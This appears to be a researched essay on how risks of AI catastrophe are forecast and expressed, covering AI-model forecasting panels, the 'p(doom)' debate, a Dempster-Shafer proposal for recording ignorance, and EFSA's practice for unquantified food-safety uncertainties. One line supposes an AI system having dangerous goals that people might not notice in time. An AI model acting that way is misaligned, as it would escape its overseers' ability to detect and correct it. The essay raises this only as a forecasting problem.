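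On 10 September the models' median forecast for the chance of an AI-caused catastrophe that kills at least 10% of humanity was 0.01% within a year, 0.47% by 2030, 6% by 2050 and 12.3% by 2100. The 2030 figure is fairly close to the LEAP experts' 0.3%, but the 2050 and 2100 figures are two to three times theirs. The models' medians imply that the risk is highest between 2030 and 2050, at nearly 0.3% a year, and about half that afterwards. LEAP's medians imply a fairly steady risk of less than 0.1% a year throughout.

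For 2050, Opus 5 gave the lowest forecast, 1.5%, and GPT-6 Astra gave the highest, 7.5%. The median of the four forecasts was 6%, which is the midpoint of the middle two, so the other two models must both have answered between 4.5% and 7.5%. The mean was lower, at just over 5%, because Opus 5's outlying forecast pulled it down.

FRI also asks the models to forecast the top score on the capabilities index six months ahead, and then to assume a score higher than their forecast. If each model assumes a score that it forecasts has a 25% chance of being exceeded, the forecast risk of catastrophe by 2030 rises by a factor of 1.42.

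The four models are a weaker panel than they appear, because they came from only two companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, and have presumably learned from much of the same text. They can also find earlier forecasts online, including LEAP's. Kauk's study suggests how much models might copy even without a web search. Kauk asked 241 language models for the probability of extinction or permanent disempowerment from AI. Their median answer was 10%, and 90% of them answered between 3.5% and 15.8%, while the same share of human researchers spanned 0% to 70%. In 18% of their explanations, the models referred to surveys, experts or forecasters. Kauk concludes that the answers probably reflect what people have written, shaped by the models' training. It would be a serious mistake for an organiser to count them as 241 independent opinions, or to extremize them because they agree.

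In Kauk's study, more expensive models, which tend to be more capable, gave higher estimates. The typical answer rose from 7.0% for the cheapest to 13.2% for the most expensive. This may be because better models understand the danger better, but nobody has shown that. The pattern also creates a problem for AIRO, because FRI replaces its models as better ones appear. If the weekly figure rises, readers will need to check whether the world has changed or only the panel. FRI could help by running the old and new models side by side for a few weeks.

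The main argument for trusting AIRO is accuracy. In July 2026 a model matched superforecasters on ForecastBench, FRI's forecasting benchmark, and FRI takes this as some evidence that AI forecasting may now be the best available. But the benchmark can only score questions whose answers become known. In the tournament, people who did well on such questions did not share a particular view about extinction, and there is no evidence yet that language models differ in this respect. Extending a trend in reported cybercrime, for example, takes different skills from judging whether an AI system will have dangerous goals and whether people will notice in time.

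AIRO includes smaller harms, with thresholds such as 100,000 deaths or $220 billion of damage. Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, considers this an advantage because people can observe smaller losses and may learn from them about larger ones. For example, if the models keep underestimating cyber incidents, readers should trust their catastrophe forecasts less. Good results would be less informative, since a year without a catastrophe can't show whether the models' 0.01% estimate was too low.

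### The dispute over "p(doom)"

In early September 2026, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote on X that he put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade above 10%. People in the field call such an estimate "p(doom)", and his started a public argument about whether anyone should state one.

*Stop trusting the extinction math* (Shendruk, 2026) calls an estimated probability of extinction by AI "a hunch with a percent sign". A chance of rain is based on physics and long records, and the risk of dying in a plane crash is based on a century of flights, but for extinction by AI there is nothing to put into the equations. Shendruk quotes the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who argue that forecasters have no special knowledge, evidence or models that would make their hunches more credible than anyone else's. On this view, combining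 the hunches doesn't help either, because it only turns many baseless numbers into one. In nearly every group in the 2022 tournament, answers about extinction ranged from 0% to about 75%.

Critics also charge that the number gets its authority from the person who states it. "More than 10%" sounds like a measurement, particularly from someone who works on the technology. The AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton recently gave a figure of 10–20%, but Scribner (2026) reports in *Here's how AI could kill us all* that he also said anyone who estimates such probabilities is "just making a wild guess". Headlines tend to give the number without the warning. The definition of "doom" also gets lost, even though some people use the word for extinction and others include a loss of human control. Even Shendruk, a careful critic, at one point changes Hubinger's "within the next decade" to "by 2030".

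FRI's own results support much of this. Long discussion didn't bring participants closer to agreement, and their accuracy on other questions didn't show whose extinction forecasts to believe. Pooling improved the tournament's short-run forecasts, but there is no evidence that it improves forecasts of extinction.

Defenders of these forecasts argue that people have to act anyway. Suppose a developer could delay a powerful model for six months at a cost of $10 billion, and a catastrophe would cost $100 trillion, roughly a year of the world's output. If the developer compares only these costs and refuses to wait, it is acting as if the delay had less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of preventing the catastrophe. It makes that assumption even if it never states a probability, but others then find the assumption harder to notice and dispute.

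A numerical estimate is easier to challenge than a verbal one. Hubinger's probability that everyone dies by about 2036 is more than five times the median LEAP expert's probability that a tenth of humanity dies by 2050, although the second event is much easier to bring about and has 14 more years to happen. Readers can ask Hubinger what those experts have missed, or ask the experts what he has missed. If he had written only that the danger was "serious", people with very different estimates could have agreed with him without noticing the difference.

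According to *Introducing LEAP*, FRI first reported a 23% probability that AI progress by 2030 would be "rapid". It changed the wording after commenters pointed out that panel members had instead estimated what share of the panel would later choose "rapid" as the best description. An expert could be almost certain that progress will be moderate and still expect 23% of colleagues to call it rapid.

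The critics can reply that many decisions don't need a number. One of the sceptics in the adversarial collaboration, whose group gave a median of about 0.1%, wrote that a 1% chance of 60% of humanity dying should lead to the same policies as a 25% chance, because both are far too high. That is a good argument for precautions that require little sacrifice or also reduce other harms. It is weaker for drastic ones, such as stopping AI development for several years, which might be justified at 25% but not at 0.1%. Harford adds that even an accurate forecast can overlook what matters. A maker of mainframe computers once carefully predicted the world's demand for computing power, but didn't ask whether people would want it in mainframes or in laptops and games consoles.

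The critics seem right about bare figures from prominent individuals, which rarely come with a definition or with reasons that anyone could check. Their case against LEAP is weaker, because the panel's figures come with a fixed event, a deadline and scenarios, and FRI can ask again when something changes. But neither kind of figure shows how much the forecaster knows. A forecaster may say 10% after years of study or because they have no idea. Lohn's alternative to p(doom) is meant to distinguish these two cases.

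## Belief and Plausibility: a proposal for putting ignorance into numbers

In May 2026 Lohn, a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, proposed that experts on AI risk report how much they don't know as well as how worried they are. The proposal uses Dempster-Shafer theory, a method of weighing evidence that began with the statistician Arthur Dempster's work in the 1960s. Glenn Shafer developed it in a 1976 book, *A Mathematical Theory of Evidence*. AI researchers took up the theory in 1981, and according to Shafer, US intelligence agencies later widely used software based on it.

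### A die with three unseen faces

Lohn explains the idea with a six-sided die. Someone has seen three of its faces, one with a star and two blank, and knows nothing about the other three. How likely is a star on the next roll?

A reasonable estimate of the chance of rolling a star is 1/3, because one of the three visible faces has a star. But only one face in six is known to have a star, so the evidence supports a star only to a degree of 1/6, which Lohn calls the Belief. Two faces are known to be blank, which leaves four that could have stars, so the Plausibility is 4/6. The difference, 3/6, is the person's ignorance about the three hidden faces. If the person could see all six faces, Belief, Plausibility and probability would be equal, although the roll would still be random.

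Lohn writes an expert's view as a triplet of certainty for, certainty against, and ignorance, which must add up to 1:

$$[C, N, I], \qquad \text{Belief} = C, \qquad \text{Plausibility} = C + I = 1 - N$$

The triplet for the die is [1/6, 2/6, 3/6].

Unlike ordinary probability, this system lets evidence support a claim without the remainder counting against it. Suppose a witness who is reliable 80% of the time accuses a man of murder. The triplet for his guilt is [0.8, 0, 0.2], because the 20% chance that the witness is unreliable is not evidence that the man is innocent. An expert who is "20% certain" of an AI catastrophe might mean [0.2, 0, 0.8], with no evidence against it and a lot of ignorance, or [0.2, 0.8, 0], with no ignorance.

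### Combining two experts

Lohn shows how much this matters with two invented experts, A and B, who are 15% and 20% certain of catastrophe. To combine their views, an analyst multiplies each part of A's view by each part of B's. The meaning of the remaining 85% and 80% doesn't affect the size of the four products, but it does affect what they count towards.

| Expert A | Expert B | Product | If the remainder is ignorance | If the remainder is certainty of no catastrophe |
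|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | Catastrophe | 0.15 × 0.20 = 0.03 | Catastrophe | Catastrophe |
| Catastrophe | Remainder | 0.15 × 0.80 = 0.12 | Catastrophe | Conflict |
| Remainder | Catastrophe | 0.85 × 0.20 = 0.17 | Catastrophe | Conflict |
| Remainder | Remainder | 0.85 × 0.80 = 0.68 | Ignorance | No catastrophe |

If the remainder is ignorance, the combined Belief is 0.03 + 0.12 + 0.17 = 0.32, and the Plausibility is 0.32 + 0.68 = 1. The combined Belief is higher than either expert's because each adds some supporting evidence and neither has any opposing evidence. The English bishop George Hooper used the same calculation in the seventeenth century for two witnesses who report the same event.

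If the remainder is certainty of no catastrophe, the conflict is 0.12 + 0.17 = 0.29, and the analyst has to decide what to do with it. Dempster's rule discards the conflict and rescales the rest to add up to 1. Catastrophe gets 0.03 / (1 − 0.29) = 0.042 and no catastrophe gets 0.68 / 0.71 = 0.958. No ignorance is left, so Belief and Plausibility are both 0.042. Yager's rule, which the computer scientist Ronald Yager proposed in 1987, counts the conflict as ignorance. Catastrophe then gets 0.03, no catastrophe gets 0.68 and ignorance gets 0.29, so Belief is 0.03 and Plausibility is 0.03 + 0.29 = 0.32.

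In *Combination of Evidence in Dempster-Shafer Theory*, Sentz and Ferson (2002) call Yager's rule the more honest reading of the evidence because it doesn't hide the disagreement. Dempster's rule makes more sense when the sources can't really contradict each other, such as two coded messages from one sender.

The choice can change what an official does. In the earlier example, a safeguard is worth buying if the chance of catastrophe is above 5%. An official who treated Belief and Plausibility as the lowest and highest reasonable probabilities would buy it if the experts' remainders were ignorance (32% to 100%) and reject it under Dempster's rule (4.2%). Under Yager's rule (3% to 32%), the official couldn't decide.

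The two rules differ much less when there is little conflict. Suppose the experts claim no ignorance but the analyst considers each only 30% reliable. Multiplying their certainties by 0.3 and counting the rest as ignorance gives [0.045, 0.255, 0.7] and [0.06, 0.24, 0.7]. Three products now support catastrophe:

0.045 × 0.06 + 0.045 × 0.7 + 0.7 × 0.06 = 0.076

The conflict is only 0.045 × 0.24 + 0.255 × 0.06 = 0.026. Dempster's rule gives a Belief of 0.078 and a Plausibility of 0.58, and Yager's gives 0.076 and 0.59. Under Dempster's rule, trusting the experts less raises the Plausibility of catastrophe from 0.042 to 0.58. The increase is consistent with knowing less, but a reader could easily mistake it for evidence that AI is more dangerous.

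### The same Belief behind very different probabilities

In the Forecasting Research Institute's adversarial collaboration, the sceptics began with a median of 0.1% and the concerned group with 25%, which is 250 times as high. Lohn points out that the two groups could still have held exactly the same Belief. To get a probability from a triplet, he divides the certainty for by the total certainty:

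$$p = \frac{C}{C+N}$$

The sceptics' triplet could be [0.0005, 0.4995, 0.5], which gives 0.0005 / (0.0005 + 0.4995) = 0.1%. The concerned group's could be [0.0005, 0.0015, 0.998], which gives 0.0005 / (0.0005 + 0.0015) = 25%. Both groups would then have a Belief of 0.0005, but the Plausibility would be about 0.5 for the sceptics and almost 1 for the concerned group. They would agree about the evidence for a catastrophe but disagree about the evidence against it and about how much anyone knows.

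Lohn doubts that this was the case, because the concerned group's argument from past extinctions suggests a higher Belief. But nobody asked the participants, and we can't tell from their probabilities alone.

He therefore wants policymakers to keep asking for a probability, but also to ask how strong the evidence is that the event will happen and how strong the evidence is that it won't. The answers give C and N, and the remainder is ignorance. If an expert's probability really is a probability, it is enough to also ask how much of the relevant information the expert has. For example, an expert who says 25% and claims to have 0.2% of the relevant information has a C of 0.25 × 0.002 = 0.0005.

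The two questions seem to be the most useful part of the proposal, even if experts answer them in words. An expert might say 50% because the evidence is weak on both sides or because it is strong on both sides. Officials need more evidence in the first case, but in the second the dispute is real, and more of the same research may not resolve it.

### Getting a probability back out

Lohn's formula leaves ignorance out of the calculation. The triplet [0.001, 0.003, 0.996] describes someone who knows almost nothing, but the formula gives 0.001 / 0.004 = 25%, the same as for [0.25, 0.75, 0]. If an analyst instead splits the ignorance evenly between the two outcomes, the first triplet gives 0.001 + 0.498 = 49.9%, while the second stays at 25%.

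An even split would also shrink the gap between the two groups from 250-fold to twofold, because the sceptics' hypothetical triplet would give 25% and the concerned group's would give 50%. Neither conversion is clearly right. Lohn's assumes that the missing evidence would resemble the evidence people already have, as the estimate of 1/3 does for the die. The even split assumes that catastrophe is as likely as not where evidence is missing, which is a strange starting point for something that has never happened. Cobb and Shenoy compare the even split with a third conversion and find that these two can also give qualitatively different results.

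The combined figure of 0.042 also depends on an unstated starting probability of 50%. With no ignorance, Dempster's rule gives the same answer as Bayes' rule for two independent experts who both began at 50%. As with extremizing, the starting probability matters a great deal. If both experts had begun at 1%, Bayes' rule would give 81% instead of 4.2%. Lohn's triplets have no place to record where the experts began.

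### Strong disagreement and shared evidence

The computer scientist Lotfi Zadeh devised the best-known objection to Dempster's rule, which Sentz and Ferson retell. One doctor says a patient has a 99% chance of meningitis and a 1% chance of a brain tumour. Another says the patient has a 99% chance of concussion and a 1% chance of the tumour. The doctors agree only about the tumour, and the product of their probabilities for it is 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001. The remaining 0.9999 is conflict. Dempster's rule discards the conflict and rescales what is left, which gives the tumour a Belief of 0.0001 / 0.0001 = 1, although both doctors thought it very unlikely.

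Yager's rule gives the tumour a Belief of 0.0001 and counts everything else as ignorance. This avoids the absurd diagnosis but loses the information that the patient probably has either meningitis or concussion.

The paradox arises because each doctor gives the other's main diagnosis a probability of exactly zero. If the analyst treats both doctors as 90% reliable, Dempster's rule gives the tumour about 1% and the other two diagnoses 47% each, with 5% ignorance. This answer is sensible, but it depends on the 90% reliability figure, which the analyst had to choose.

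Shared evidence is a bigger problem for AI. Shafer's book requires the sources to rest on "entirely distinct bodies of evidence", which experts on AI risk rarely have. Suppose ten experts read the same articles and all say 20%. Any ordinary average is 20%, but the theory gives very different answers:

| What the other 80% means | Rule | Belief | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignorance | Either | 0.89 | 1 |
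| Certainty of no catastrophe | Dempster's | 0.000001 | 0.000001 |
| Certainty of no catastrophe | Yager's | 0.0000001 | 0.89 |

Yager's rule calculates high conflict even when ten experts give the same answer, because it multiplies one expert's 20% by another's 80%.

Lohn's remedy for shared evidence is to apply logarithmic pooling to each part of the triplet, so pooling ten identical triplets gives the same triplet back. His two experts with 30% reliability get [0.052, 0.248, 0.7], which is reasonable. But a single zero can ruin the result, as it can in ordinary logarithmic pooling. Suppose expert A gives [0.15, 0, 0.85] and expert B gives [0.2, 0.8, 0]. A's zero makes the pooled certainty against catastrophe zero, and B's zero does the same to the ignorance. Only the certainty for catastrophe is left, and rescaling raises it to 1, even though the experts were only 15% and 20% certain.

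### What Belief measures

Pearl (1990), in *Reasoning with Belief Functions*, makes a more basic criticism. He interprets Belief as the probability that the evidence is enough to prove a claim, but people making decisions usually want the probability that the claim is true. For example, an engineer deciding whether to replace a component wants to know how likely it is to be faulty, whether or not anyone can prove it.

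Pearl illustrates the difference with a sandwich. Mary has made either a ham or a turkey sandwich, and Peter will guess which by tossing a fair coin. Paul wins $1,000 if Peter is right. Paul's chance of winning is 50%, but his Belief that he will win is zero, because neither heads nor tails guarantees it while the filling is unknown. If Mary tells Paul the filling, his Belief rises to 0.5, whether it is ham or turkey. Someone who acted on Belief might therefore pay to learn the filling, although the answer can't change the odds.

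Another of Pearl's examples challenges the idea that the gap between Belief and Plausibility measures ignorance. One of three prisoners is guilty, each with a probability of 1/3. The first prisoner asks a jailer to name one of the other two who is innocent, and the jailer names the second. If the first prisoner is guilty, the jailer could have named either of the others, and nobody knows how the jailer would choose. Depending on how the jailer chooses, the probability that the first prisoner is guilty could be anything from 0 to 1/2. Dempster's rule gives exactly 1/2 for both Belief and Plausibility, so the gap is zero even though the jailer's way of choosing is still unknown.

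According to Pearl's *Rejoinder to Comments on "Reasoning With Belief Functions"*, most of the specialists who replied agreed that the theory does not represent ignorance as a range of possible probabilities. Lohn also warns that Belief and Plausibility aren't always bounds on a probability, but his die example encourages readers to think of them that way.

Lohn quotes Pearl's praise for the theory as a "rich language" for describing evidence, but in the next sentence Pearl says that the available methods of combining evidence can't use that richness. Pearl would use the theory only to record what people say, then convert it into ordinary evidence for Bayes' rule. Under his conversion, being 20% sure of something, with the other 80% assigned to ignorance, multiplies its odds by 1 / (1 − 0.2) = 1.25. Lohn's two experts would together multiply the odds of catastrophe by 1.47. A reader who started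 at 2% would move to 2.9%, which is far less alarming than a combined Belief of 0.32.

### The Bayesian reply

Bayesians can represent ignorance without a new theory. Suppose two forecasters both put the chance of failure at 10%, but the first holds that estimate as firmly as if it rested on 100 failures in 1,000 similar cases, and the second as if it rested on one failure in ten. If ten more cases pass without a failure, the first should move to 100 / 1,010, or 9.9%, and the second to 1 / 20, or 5%. Before seeing those cases, each can express how firm the estimate is as a distribution over possible failure rates, which would be narrow for the first forecaster and wide for the second.

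Lohn objects that such distributions have a definite shape, which analysts can rarely justify. Imprecise probability avoids this by using a set of probabilities, often a simple range. For the die, the range is 1/6 to 4/6, the same two numbers as Belief and Plausibility. For the first prisoner, it is 0 to 1/2, which still shows the ignorance. Kyburg shows in *Bayesian and Non-Bayesian Evidential Updating* that sets of probabilities can represent everything that Shafer's system can. He also shows that after uncertain evidence, Dempster's rule can produce narrower intervals than Bayesian updating.

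Shafer regards imprecise probability as a different theory from his own. It is based on comparing evidence to bets that someone would accept, while his is based on comparing evidence to witnesses who are only sometimes reliable. He doesn't claim that either is the only rational way to reason, and thinks each should be judged by whether it produces useful arguments. Pearl notes that ranges are often too wide to be informative. For AI catastrophes, though, a wide range may be accurate, and it seems easier to defend than a narrow answer that depends on the combination rule.

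### Whether officials would understand it better

The June 2026 review by Kutej and Rass groups Dempster-Shafer theory with two other alternatives to probability, fuzzy logic and possibility theory. Fuzzy logic lets something belong partly to a category, so 900,000 deaths could count as mostly "catastrophic" instead of falling just short of a threshold of a million. Possibility theory rates how possible an outcome is, given partial knowledge. Kutej and Rass find these methods useful when knowledge is vague or incomplete, but warn that the inputs are highly subjective and that no common standard exists for calibrating them. They leave imprecise probability out of their main classification because they consider it less tied to everyday risk management.

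Lohn accepts that experts would still be guessing, and he calls asking for Belief and asking for probability "both attempts to quantify the unknowable". Belief might be less accurate, because analysts have more practice with probabilities, or more accurate, if an expert's reliability is easier to judge than the truth of what they say. He mainly argues that the extra numbers would help people think and communicate about risk. This claim could be tested, but he had not seen anyone try the numbers on AI risk. Kutej and Rass report that studies comparing such methods on the same problem are rare.

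A trial could start with Lohn's die, because the organisers would know the right answers. They could give each official one of three descriptions at random: a probability of 33%, a probability of 33% with a range of 17% to 67%, or a Belief of 17% with a Plausibility of 67%. They would then ask each official how much they would pay to see another face before betting on a star. Officials who understood how much was unknown should pay more than a comparison group told that all six faces were visible and two had stars. The organisers should also check how many officials read a Plausibility of 67% as a 67% chance.

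A second round could use a decision about AI, such as whether to delay a model's release for more testing. The comparison with the simple range matters most, because if officials do just as well with a range, they have little reason to learn Dempster's or Yager's rule, though they could still ask Lohn's two questions.

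## European food safety: reporting what was not quantified

The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA), which advises the EU on risks in food, uses ordinary probabilities and describes in words whatever they leave out, whereas Lohn would turn an expert's ignorance into numbers. *Guidance on Uncertainty Analysis in Scientific Assessments* (Benford, Halldorsson and colleagues, 2018) sets out the binding rules for all EFSA assessments. An older guide, EFSA (2014), explains how to question the experts. *Scientific Committee 131st Plenary meeting* (EFSA, 2026) reports that a preliminary review found both guides still valid. EFSA's final list of guides to revise is expected in spring 2027.

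### From a list of doubts to a probability

Assessors first define the question precisely enough that a study could in principle answer it. They remove words such as "high", which is vague, and "safe", which implies a decision about acceptable risk that is for officials to make.

Assessors then list every source of uncertainty they can find. A checklist helps them look for problems in the data, such as missing studies or unrepresentative samples, and in the method, such as factors a model leaves out. In routine assessments, they can skip uncertainties that the standard procedure already allows for.

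Next, they give a probability that reflects the combined effect of as many of these doubts as possible. EFSA offers a scale of nine ranges, from "almost impossible" (0–1%) to "almost certain" (99–100%). An expert who finds it hard to choose can start with all nine and cross out any that aren't credible. If the expert can't cross out any, the answer is "inconclusive" or "unknown".

Assessors may still be unable to quantify some uncertainties. For each one, they state which part of the assessment it affects, what causes it, why they couldn't quantify it, what they assumed about it and what would reduce it. The probability then holds only under those assumptions. Benford and colleagues warn that assessors who state no assumption about an uncertainty are usually assuming that it has no effect.

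They also forbid assessors to call an unquantified doubt "minor", "large" or "unlikely". An assessor who can call a doubt minor knows something about its size, and should revise the probability to include it.

### Pesticides in ten diets

Craig, Dujardin and colleagues (2020) followed this procedure in *Cumulative dietary risk characterisation of pesticides that have acute effects on the nervous system*. One of their two assessments covered 47 pesticides that block an enzyme in the nervous system. They wanted to know whether ten groups of Europeans, including German adults and Dutch toddlers, had eaten too much of these pesticides combined between 2014 and 2016.

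For each pesticide, toxicologists look for the highest dose that caused no visible harm in animal studies. Dividing this dose by the amount someone eats in a day gives a margin of exposure. The margins for several pesticides combine as follows:

$$\frac{1}{M} = \frac{1}{M_1} + \frac{1}{M_2} + \dots + \frac{1}{M_n}$$

A toddler with a margin of 200 for one pesticide and 300 for another has a combined margin of 120. EU governments had agreed that the combined margin should be at least 100 even at the 99.9th percentile of exposure, which only one day's diet in 1,000 exceeds. A computer model based on food surveys and residue tests gave a margin of 95 for German adults and 40 for Dutch toddlers. Eight of the ten groups had margins below 100.

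But the model used deliberately cautious assumptions. For example, if nobody had measured how much of a pesticide survives cooking or processing, the model assumed that all of it did. It left out some things that would make the margins worse, though, such as breakdown products of the pesticides and all foods from animals. The assessors found 34 sources of uncertainty, 30 in the data and four in the method.

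For each source of uncertainty, experts estimated how much the margin for German adults would change if they had perfect information about it. They considered only one group because repeating the exercise for all ten would have taken ten times as long, and tired experts make worse judgements. They struggled with one source, residues of unapproved pesticides that the model didn't include. After the meeting, they checked the monitoring records, found few cases and no high levels in foods that people eat often and in large amounts, and concluded that the effect was limited.

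### The Sheffield method

The experts then judged the combined effect of all these sources using a method developed at the University of Sheffield. EFSA's 2014 guide describes this method alongside Delphi and Cooke's method, which weights experts by how well they answer test questions.

Each expert first works alone. To reduce anchoring, they give the lowest and highest plausible values before the median, and then the two quartiles. The median and quartiles divide the range into four equally likely parts. Software fits a curve to each expert's answers.

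The experts then meet, compare their curves and explain their reasoning. A trained facilitator asks them to agree on what a rational impartial observer would believe after seeing the evidence and hearing the discussion. The observer's view doesn't have to be an average of the experts' views. If four experts rely on a study and the fifth shows it was flawed, the observer should side with the fifth. Imagining an observer also makes agreement easier, because experts can keep their own opinions while accepting that an outsider would give some weight to their colleagues' opinions.

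The facilitator now asks for probabilities to stop the experts from repeating their earlier figures. In the pesticide study, the group agreed that perfect information about exposure would multiply the German adults' margin by between 0.9 and 3. They gave a 65% probability to a factor above 1.5 and a 30% probability to a factor above 2. For toxicology, the range was 0.5 to 6, with a 75% probability of a factor above 2.

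The obvious weakness is that the experts are neither tested, as in Cooke's method, nor anonymous to one another, as in Delphi. A persuasive colleague could sway the whole group, and there is no real observer to object. EFSA publishes the experts' names and reasoning but not who said what, so they can speak freely but can't be scored individually.

The full method also takes time. EFSA now teaches a semi-formal version as well (Sahlin, 2024, *Online training courses on Expert Knowledge Elicitation*). For *Welfare assessment of turkeys (Meleagris gallopavo gallopavo) on farm*, each expert first judged the selected conclusions independently. The group then discussed each conclusion and agreed on one of three levels of certainty: more than 50%, at least 66% or at least 90%.

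### How judgement changed the result

A computer multiplied the model's margins by random draws from the experts' two curves, producing ten million values for each group of consumers.

| Group | Margin from the model (95% range) | Margin with the experts' judgements (95% range) | Final probability of a margin below 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| German adults | 95 (73–120) | 429 (152–1,013) | Under 1% |
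| Bulgarian children | 49 (36–63) | 218 (77–518) | 1–10% |
| Dutch toddlers | 40 (33–50) | 183 (66–424) | 5–20% |

For Dutch toddlers, the calculation gave a 12% probability of a margin below 100, assuming that errors about exposure and errors about toxicology were independent. The probability rose to 16% with a correlation of 0.5 and to 19% with a perfect correlation. The model did not allow for washing and peeling, which probably made the toddlers' margin look too low, because apples and table grapes account for much of their highest exposures. The experts settled on a probability of 5–20%, which EFSA reports as 80–95% certainty that exposure did not reach the level that would call for action.

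Dutch toddlers clearly failed the test according to the model alone, but probably passed once the experts had considered what the model left out. The direction of this change is believable because governments had asked for cautious assumptions. In a separate check, the margins rose by a factor of 1.6 to 2.5 under the assumption that no residue survived processing wherever data were missing.

The size of the change is harder to trust. All seven experts also co-wrote the report. They ran out of time at their three-day meeting, so one of them drafted the final probabilities and the others commented by email. This differs considerably from the Sheffield method as EFSA describes it. Officials could still learn something useful from the cautious model without relying on the experts. When the analysts left out food samples that clearly exceeded the legal limits, its margin for Dutch toddlers was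 172, which suggests that enforcing the limits would help.

### Gaps outside the percentage

Craig and colleagues included all 34 sources in the probability. The most serious gaps were outside the question they had agreed to answer. The study doesn't cover long-term exposure, exposure other than through food, diseases such as dementia, or harm to the developing brain. The introduction states these limits, but the summary reports the certainty for toddlers without mentioning the developing brain.

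EFSA's rules allow this. Once officials have accepted a question as a suitable basis for their decision, the assessors don't have to analyse doubts about whether it was the right question. This keeps assessments manageable, but it also means that a gap can disappear through the choice of question. An entry for the developing brain, following EFSA's own list, might look like this:

| What to record | Example entry |
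|---|---|
| Part affected | The harmful effects that the assessment covers |
| Cause | Companies' regulatory files contain too few studies of the developing brain |
| Why there is no figure | We can't say which of the pesticides cause this harm, or at what dose |
| Assumption | The stated certainty applies only to the effects we studied |
| What would help | Studies of young animals for the pesticides that children eat most |

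In *Update of the risk assessment on emerging and novel brominated flame retardants in food*, Knutsen, Åkesson and colleagues (2026) reviewed 27 flame retardants but had enough data to assess the risk from food for only three. They concluded that none of the three raised a health concern, and were at least 90% certain of nearly all their conclusions.

These reassuring results cover only three of the 27 substances. The panel considers three of the other 24 both carcinogenic and damaging to DNA, and nobody has the data to estimate how much of them people eat. Knutsen and colleagues list the missing data for each substance, so readers can see that the most worrying chemicals are among those without a risk estimate. If they had published only the three results, readers would not have learned about those chemicals.

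### Why write down a risk without a number

The main reason to record unquantified risks is that people tend to treat an omitted risk as zero, as the flame retardants illustrate. Readers could have made this mistake in 2007, when the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) projected that sea level would rise 18 to 59 centimetres by the 2090s. The range left out any future acceleration of ice flow from Greenland and Antarctica, because scientists understood it too poorly. A reader who missed this caveat would have taken 59 centimetres for the worst case.

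A forced number can be just as misleading. Suppose an official insists on a figure and a scientist reluctantly says 1%. If the next report repeats the 1% without the scientist's doubts, the risk will rank below one carefully measured at 2%. Kutej and Rass find that many established methods reduce uncertainty to single estimates without showing the possible range or the assumptions.

EFSA usually responds to this problem by widening the range rather than removing the number. That seems right whenever experts can rule out some values. An expert who is sure that a probability is below 30% should say so, even if they have no idea whether it is 1% or 20%. Using words alone makes sense only when experts cannot rule out any values.

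A written reason also lets later assessors check whether it still applies. EFSA's companion volume, *The principles and methods behind EFSA's Guidance on Uncertainty Analysis in Scientific Assessment*, describes uncertainty as "personal and temporal", meaning it belongs to particular assessors at a particular time. The IPCC had named the specific process missing from its sea-level range, so later authors knew what to look for. They could not have told when a general warning that "other factors may apply" was out of date.

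### Break-even analysis

Officials can sometimes act without knowing the probability at all. They work out how much a safeguard would have to reduce the risk to be worth its cost, and then ask whether a reduction that large is plausible. If the safeguard costs $C$ a year and the loss would be $L$, the yearly probability has to fall by at least

$$\Delta p = \frac{C}{L}$$

Suppose a safeguard costs €10 million a year and the possible loss is €50 billion. The safeguard pays for itself if it lowers the yearly probability of that loss by at least 10 million / 50 billion, or 1 in 5,000. If it would prevent half of such disasters, it is worth buying when their yearly probability is above 1 in 2,500, but that threshold rises to 1 in 500 if it would prevent only a tenth of them.

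This is much easier than estimating the probability. If one expert says 1 in 1,000 and another says 1 in 50, their estimates differ 20-fold, but both should buy the safeguard that prevents half of the disasters. If one had said 1 in 10,000, their disagreement would affect the decision and deserve more research. US regulators have used the technique for years. Circular A-4, which the White House budget office issued in 2003, recommends it when a rule has important benefits that nobody can value in money.

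EFSA's ban on words such as "minor" is logical, but it leaves readers unable to tell which of several gaps deserves attention. The same idea offers a way round this. If the experts had been unable to judge the effect of leaving out breakdown products, they could still have reported that the Dutch toddlers' margin of 183 would fall below 100 only if this omission had inflated it by a factor of more than 1.8. For German adults, the factor would have to be more than 4.3. An official could then see where the error would matter first, although neither figure implies anything about its size.

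Break-even analysis works badly for extreme losses. If the loss were €50 trillion, the same €10 million safeguard would pay for itself by lowering the yearly probability by 1 in 5 million, and nobody can tell whether it does. Almost any imaginable disaster would then justify spending €10 million, and people can imagine an unlimited number of disasters. The method also leaves out risks that the safeguard creates. It suits cases where the reduction needed to break even is large enough for experts to have a view on whether the safeguard achieves it.

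### Words, boilerplate and cover

Critics of verbal assessments have good evidence that readers misunderstand them. David Budescu and colleagues (2014), in *The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world*, gave people in 24 countries sentences from the climate panel's reports and asked what probabilities the authors had in mind. Participants who could look up the panel's definitions still gave answers closer to 50% than the panel intended. Those who saw the numerical range next to the word in each sentence did better.

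Such errors can matter a great deal. The panel uses "very likely" for a probability of at least 90%. A reader who takes it to mean 70% thinks the opposite outcome is at least three times as likely as the authors do. Even official definitions differ:

| Term | EFSA | Climate panel |
|---|---|---|
| Very likely | 90–95% | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–90% | 66–100% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% | 33–66% |
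| Unlikely | 10–33% | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 5–10% | 0–10% |

A 2% risk is "unlikely" in a climate report but "extremely unlikely" in a food report. To prevent confusion, EFSA tells its assessors to always print the range after the word, as in "Likely (66–90% probability)". When a risk has no number, assessors may not use words about its size or likelihood, which at least stops them from using a vague term in place of an estimate.

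Another objection is that lists of unquantified risks turn into boilerplate. American companies have to describe the main risks to their business every year, and many of these lists grew long and generic, partly because leaving out a risk could lead to a lawsuit. In 2020 the US Securities and Exchange Commission responded by requiring a short summary for lists longer than 15 pages. It also told companies to put risks that could apply to any business at the end, under a separate heading. EFSA similarly doesn't require its assessors to repeat in every report that science is incomplete or that there may be "unknown unknowns". A simple test for boilerplate is whether an entry could appear unchanged in a report on a different subject.

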